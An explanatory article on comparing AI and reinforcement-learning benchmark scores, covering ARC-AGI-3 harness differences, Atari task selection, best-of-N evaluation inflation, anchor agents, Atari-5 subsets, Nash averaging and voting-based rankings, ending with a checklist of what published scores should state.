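Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% on the official list must be an adapter score, since the model scores 81.2% on the Standard harness. The list therefore mixes the two harnesses in one column, with GPT-5.6's 7.78% from the Standard harness and GPT-6's 99.95% from the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared these two scores directly. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 to 62.7% for GPT-6, which is still a very large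 gain for two months.

The choice of harness also changes the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points without it.

Differences between the top scores mean little. One game is worth at most 1/55 of the total, or 1.8 points, so the 2.3 points between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are little more than one failed game. ARC Prize runs each test only once. GPT-6 Astra's six adapter scores, one for each level of reasoning effort, ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the best came from "high" effort, not "max".

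The weaker scores on the official list are still spread out, at 72.44% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 10.05% for Grok 4.7, 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.42% for Meta's Muse Spark Open.

GPT-6.2 Astra's total of 100% means that it finished every level, because no game's score can exceed the share of levels completed. It could still have fallen short of the human baseline on some levels, contrary to ARC Prize's description, because a level can score up to 115% and strong levels can make up for weaker ones. GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort with the adapter, scored 98.6%. It used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

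RHAE cannot measure further progress in these games, for the same reason that the optimality gap could not rank agents after Agent57. An agent that needed half as many actions as GPT-6.2 Astra would also score 100%. ARC Prize says it does not claim GPT-6 Astra is an artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

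## Comparing scores across task sets of different difficulty

Every normalised score depends on the tasks as well as the agent, so two agents that each average 0.5 on different task sets may not be equally good. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 than on the semi-private ones, apparently because the public games are easier.

### Hard for people and hard for agents

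The human anchor is a person's score, which is a poor guide to how hard those points are for a learning program to earn. An agent of modest skill will average a far higher human-normalised score on games like Boxing, where the human tester barely beat random play, than on games like Pong.

The share of the maximum does not measure difficulty either. People can cope with games that give no reward for hundreds of actions, perhaps because they recognise doors, keys and ladders. According to *Atari-5*, many algorithms do no better than random play in such games. Difficulty for people and difficulty for agents can differ so much that DIAMOND scores far above the human tester on one half of Atari 100k and far below on the other.

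Benchmark designers also shift the average when they choose and weight tasks. ARC Prize dropped games that baffled its human testers, and Li and colleagues gave triple weight to games that agents had found hard. Both choices lower agents' scores relative to people's, whereas the choice of games for Atari 100k raised agents' relative scores.

### Why Atari 100k has 26 games

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) introduced the 26 games together with SimPLe, an agent that learns to predict the next screen and practises on those predictions. The paper describes the games as solvable with existing algorithms, but the criterion in a footnote is weaker, requiring only that either SimPLe or Rainbow got a non-random result after 100,000 interactions.

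By that rule, the missing games are the ones where neither agent had learned anything, so scores on them would have been close to zero. An agent that averages 0.5 on the 26 games and 0.05 on the other 31 in the standard set has a mean of only about 0.26 over all 57.

The rule made sense for comparing how fast two agents learn, since a game where both score nothing doesn't show which is faster. It is less suitable for measuring general ability. An agent that learned Montezuma's Revenge in two hours would get no credit for it on Atari 100k, because the set doesn't include that game. The 26 games are also not all easy. They include Private Eye, and SimPLe's average in Bank Heist was no better than random play, so Bank Heist presumably qualified through Rainbow.

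### The same benchmark under different rules

"Atari" results can differ in nearly everything except the console.

| Results | Games | Training per game | Score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and colleagues | 26 | 400,000 frames | Average of five runs |
| Zhang and colleagues, *ANO* | 40 | 24 million frames | Average over the last 2% of training |
| Agarwal and colleagues, reanalysis | 55 | 200 million frames, sticky actions | Average after training |
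| Agent57 | 57 | Up to 100 billion frames | Best average during training |

Zhang and colleagues call their 40 games the full Atari benchmark. Their IQM of 0.935 may not be comparable with another paper's "full Atari" result, which may come from different games and a very different amount of training.

The rules of play also affect scores, though sometimes only slightly. When Kaiser and colleagues retrained SimPLe with sticky actions, the results hardly changed in most games. Time limits can change the task itself. *Atari-5* points out that in the shooting game Demon Attack, a short limit rewards taking risks to score quickly, while a long one rewards staying alive.

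Scores reported under the same agent name are not always comparable. The "Rainbow" in the reanalysis by Agarwal and colleagues lacks three components of the original agent. The original results also came from a single run per game without sticky actions. *Atari-5* lists a median of 223% for Rainbow in its own data and 147% in a later paper that ran Rainbow again.

Work from 2026 uses better statistics than most older papers, but researchers still define the final score in different ways. Zhang and colleagues recalculated their IQMs with different averaging windows. The table compares their training rule, ANO, with PPO and two other rules.

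| Method | Last 2% of training | Last 10% | Last 50% | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANO | 0.935 | 0.914 | 0.810 | 0.561 |
| PAPO | 0.929 | 0.919 | 0.791 | 0.489 |
| SPO | 0.901 | 0.886 | 0.783 | 0.529 |
| PPO | 0.887 | 0.900 | 0.772 | 0.488 |

ANO's IQM falls from 0.935 to 0.561 only because the longest window includes the period when the agent was still learning the basics. The ranking also changes, with PAPO first in the 10% window but third over the whole run. On simulated robots, ANO leads over the last 2% of training, but PPO leads over the whole run, by 0.565 to 0.533.

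In *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) changed how DQN samples its stored experience so that it learned more often from recent experience. On 56 Atari games, this raised the area under the learning curve of the IQM by 18.9%. That area depends on how early the agent learns as well as how well it plays at the end, so the gain could come from faster learning alone, with no improvement in the final score.

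### CURL, DER and the best of ten

CURL's published median was higher than DER's partly because the two papers scored their agents differently. CURL evaluated its agent ten times during training and reported the highest result.

Taking the maximum over several evaluations raises a score even when the agent is not improving. Suppose an agent's true level is 0.20 throughout, and each evaluation has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of ten evaluations will average about 0.28.

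When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER in the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published result. Their 100 runs per game, all scored by the standard procedure, are strong evidence that DER is the better agent.

SUNRISE, another Atari 100k agent, scored higher partly because its researchers tried eight configurations, with three runs each, and kept the best one for each game. Agarwal and colleagues did the same with DER but varied a setting that had no effect, so the eight "configurations" differed only by chance. This procedure accounted for much of SUNRISE's reported lead over DER.

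### An agent that plays both sets

Suppose agent X averages 1.4 on an easy task set, agent Y averages 0.6 on a hard one, and nobody has tested either agent on the other set. X seems more than twice as good as Y. A researcher then runs a third agent, the *anchor agent*, on both sets.

| Task set | Agent tested | Its score | Anchor agent's score | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | X | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 0.88 |
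| Hard | Y | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 1.50 |

X scores below the anchor agent and Y scores above it. Relative to the anchor, Y is 0.4 ahead of X, although Y's raw score is 0.8 lower.

Subtracting the anchor's score assumes that a score equals the agent's skill minus the difficulty of the tasks. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) show in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that average skill and average difficulty explain a table of results only if every score has that form. Under this assumption, every agent would score 1.2 points lower on the hard set than on the easy one, so Y would score 1.8 on the easy set and X would score 0.2 on the hard one. A researcher could check both predictions by running the agents.

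Real agents often have particular strengths, which can make the correction go in the wrong direction. Fan notes that Go-Explore, an agent built for games with rare rewards, had a higher mean human-normalised score than Agent57 but did badly in Breakout and Boxing. Using Go-Explore as the anchor would make a set of exploration games look easy. In the example, a different anchor that scored 1.1 on the easy set and 0.7 on the hard set would put X 0.3 ahead of it and Y 0.1 behind, reversing the order of X and Y.

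Differences and ratios can also give different rankings. If the anchor agent had scored 1.0 and 0.3, X would have the larger difference (0.4 against 0.3) and Y the larger ratio (2.0 against 1.4). *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, points out that using ratios assumes that difficulty rises in proportion to the baseline's score.

Averaging ratios over games is riskier still. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) warn in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that the ranking can depend on which algorithm is in the denominator. Suppose one agent scores 20 and 10 in two games and another scores 10 and 20. Dividing either agent's scores by the other's gives an average ratio of 1.25, so each looks 25% better than the other. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 in both cases.

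An anchor agent must also be properly tuned for the comparison. SimPLe beat Rainbow in almost every game after 100,000 interactions, but Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow for a million. When other researchers tuned Rainbow for 100,000 interactions, their versions beat SimPLe in 13 of the 26 games and lost in the other 13. If the anchor agent in the example was badly tuned on the hard set, that could account for all of Y's lead.

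The correction adds noise because it combines four measured averages. If each has a standard error of 0.1, the corrected lead of 0.4 has a standard error of 0.2, so the true lead could plausibly be from about 0 to 0.8.

An agent can beat the anchor agent and still not be good. Bellemare and colleagues describe a scale on which the worst of the compared agents gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the game Venture, a method called BASS got 1.0 on this scale, although none of the agents came close to a human score.

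This remedy would be most convincing with several anchor agents of different kinds, all trained under one protocol. If every anchor gives the same order for X and Y, that order is probably right. If the anchors give different orders, the two task sets test different skills and no single correction will work.

### Shared games and head-to-head wins

When two papers publish a score for every game, a reader can often compare them without an anchor agent by dropping the games that only one paper used, normalising the rest with one table of human scores and averaging again. If the papers also publish scores for each run, the reader can recalculate the IQM and the optimality gap. These recalculations do not correct for differences in training.

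On shared games, the *probability of improvement* makes human reference scores unnecessary. Agarwal and colleagues calculate it by pairing every run of X in a game with every run of Y. A pair counts 1 if X's score is higher, one half if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise. The average over all pairs is the probability for that game, and

P(X > Y) = (sum of the probabilities for all M games) / M.

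If X's three runs in a game score 5, 7 and 9 points and Y's score 4, 6 and 8, X wins six of the nine pairs, so the probability that a random run of X beats a random run of Y is 0.67. Multiplying every score by 1,000 or changing the human reference doesn't change this probability, because only the order of the scores counts. Agarwal and colleagues call a result above 0.5 statistically significant if its confidence interval excludes 0.5.

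The choice of games still affects the result. If X beats Y in 80% of pairs in shooting games and 30% in mazes, the probability of improvement is 0.70 on a set with four shooting games for every maze and 0.40 on a set with four mazes for every shooting game. The probability of improvement cannot be computed for X and Y in the earlier example because they share no games.

### Five games in place of 57

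Researchers have often used subsets of the 57 Atari games, mainly because running the full set is expensive. *Atari-5* estimates that, at 2022 cloud prices, one run on all 57 games would have cost $10,670 to $35,759 for Rainbow and $30,673 to $110,352 for Agent57. The original 2013 paper on DQN used seven games, and a later paper used five of those.

Those subsets can be poor predictors of results on the full benchmark. The seven DQN games predict an agent's median over the 57 games with a typical error of 38.9%, whereas a single well-chosen game, Name This Game, predicts it with an error of 27.4%.

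The Atari-5 paper collected published results for 62 algorithms, normalised them with human scores and took logarithms so that very high scores would not dominate. For every set of five games with enough data, it fitted a weighted sum of the log scores to each algorithm's median across the full benchmark. The best set was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. Its estimates were typically within about 10% of the true median, and using ten games reduced the error to about 7%.

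This works because scores in many Atari games rise and fall together. Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, two very similar maze games, are the most closely correlated pair. Skiing is the exception, as agents that do well in Alien tend to do worse in it.

The researchers then tested Atari-5 on a paper that they had not used for the fit:

| Agent | True median | Atari-5 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| C51 | 109% | 96% |
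| IQN | 129% | 95% |
| C2D | 133% | 111% |
| Rainbow | 147% | 118% |

The Atari-5 estimates were too low by 18.9% on average. Relative to Rainbow, the errors shrank to 6.7%, because the estimates were all low by a similar proportion. They ranked the algorithms correctly, except that they put C51 ahead of IQN, which actually led by 20 percentage points. Atari-5 is therefore more reliable for detecting large differences between algorithms than small ones.

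Atari-5 poorly predicts scores in hard exploration games, and *Atari-5* advises testing those separately. It also recommends comparing Atari-5 estimates only with each other, and not using them when the game settings differ. The weights come from past algorithms, so a new agent with an unusual mix of strengths could break the correlations. Any improvement in the other 52 games alone would leave the agent's estimate unchanged. Double Dunk is also an awkward choice because the tester's margin there is so small that the estimate depends on which table of human scores the researcher uses.

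### Weighting tasks by difficulty

Other methods estimate the difficulty of tasks or weight tasks by it. Jordan and colleagues discuss *policy percentiles*, which use random search instead of a human as the reference. A researcher generates many random policies (fixed rules for choosing actions) and finds the fraction that score lower than the agent. If an agent beats 99.9% of them in one game and 60% in another, the first result is much harder to get by chance, regardless of how a person would score. The method fails in games where random search almost never finds a good policy, which are often the games where better measurement would help most. In these games, a mediocre agent and an excellent one would both beat nearly all the random policies.

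Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging*, which treats evaluation as a game between two players. One picks an agent and wants a high score, and the other picks a task and wants a low one. At the Nash equilibrium, the second player's strategy gives a weight to each task. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one with the most evenly spread weights. Each agent's rating is its average score under those weights.

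With Nash averaging, duplicate tasks don't distort the result. Suppose agent P scores 1 and 0 on two tasks and agent Q scores 0 and 1, so their means are equal. Adding a copy of the first task raises P's ordinary mean to 0.67 and lowers Q's to 0.33. Nash averaging splits half the weight between the two copies, gives the other half to the remaining task, and still rates both agents at 0.5.

On Atari results from 2018, Nash averaging tied the human reference with the best agents, whereas ordinary averages put the agents well ahead. Nash averaging probably gave more weight to games where agents failed.

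That tendency is also its main weakness. If every agent scores lower on the hard set than on the easy one, the opponent always picks the hard set, and the easy tasks get no weight. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, object to this filtering of tasks. They add that the ratings can change a great deal depending on which agents are included, and that scores must already be comparable between tasks, so the method still needs normalisation.

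*Position* extends the idea to the baseline by replacing the single algorithm in the denominator with a weighted combination of all the algorithms. It finds these weights, together with the task weights, from an equilibrium. This removes the arbitrary choice of baseline, but it makes scores harder to interpret, and adding a new algorithm can change the scores of all the others.

### Letting the tasks vote

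Lanctot and colleagues avoid normalisation by treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst. Scores in seconds, points or goals then cause no difficulty, because only the order within each task counts. What remains is to choose a voting rule, and the rules differ in what they guarantee:

- *Condorcet consistency*: an agent that wins a majority of tasks against every other agent comes first.
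- *Population consistency*: if two separate groups of tasks agree on a winner, the combined group has the same winner.
- *Clone consistency*: adding near-copies of an agent does not change the ranking of the others.

No deterministic rule can satisfy both of the first two conditions. In an invented pentathlon with three competitors, A, B and C, C beats each rival in most events, so any Condorcet-consistent rule puts C first. A rule that counts only first places ties A and C.

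The researchers favour *maximal lotteries*, a rule that satisfies all three conditions and gives each agent a probability of winning instead of naming one winner. Rainbow came first in all four rankings of Atari agents that they tabulate. Dist-DQN came second in three of them and A3C in the other.

Voting removes the need for human anchors, but the choice of tasks still matters. Clone consistency covers copies of agents but not copies of tasks, so adding ten shooting games adds ten votes for the agent that is good at them. Lanctot and colleagues accept this because they want evaluators to decide how much each task should count. Like the probability of improvement, votes also leave out the size of a win, and a task provides no vote between X and Y if only one of them has played it.

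Recent work concentrates on overlapping tasks. These are now a problem for language models too, since many of their test prompts measure the same skill. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) explains that Nash averaging is maximal lotteries with general scores in place of vote margins. Later extensions to games with many players no longer guarantee protection against clones, so the paper proposes a rating that does. It is meant to let evaluators include all their data without first removing duplicates. That would reduce arguments about which tasks to include, but evaluators would still have to run the agents on the same tasks.

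### What a published score has to state

- The name of every game or task, how the researchers chose them, and any weights.
- The raw reference scores, and who or what produced them.
- The amount of training per game in frames, or the number of trials and the harness for a fixed model.
- The rules of play, including sticky actions, time limits and what the agent can observe.
- Whether the score is final, the best during training or an average over a stated window, and how the researchers chose the settings.
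- The number of runs, the type of average, any cap and a confidence interval.
- The score of every run in every game, and the scores of at least one well-known agent trained under the same conditions.
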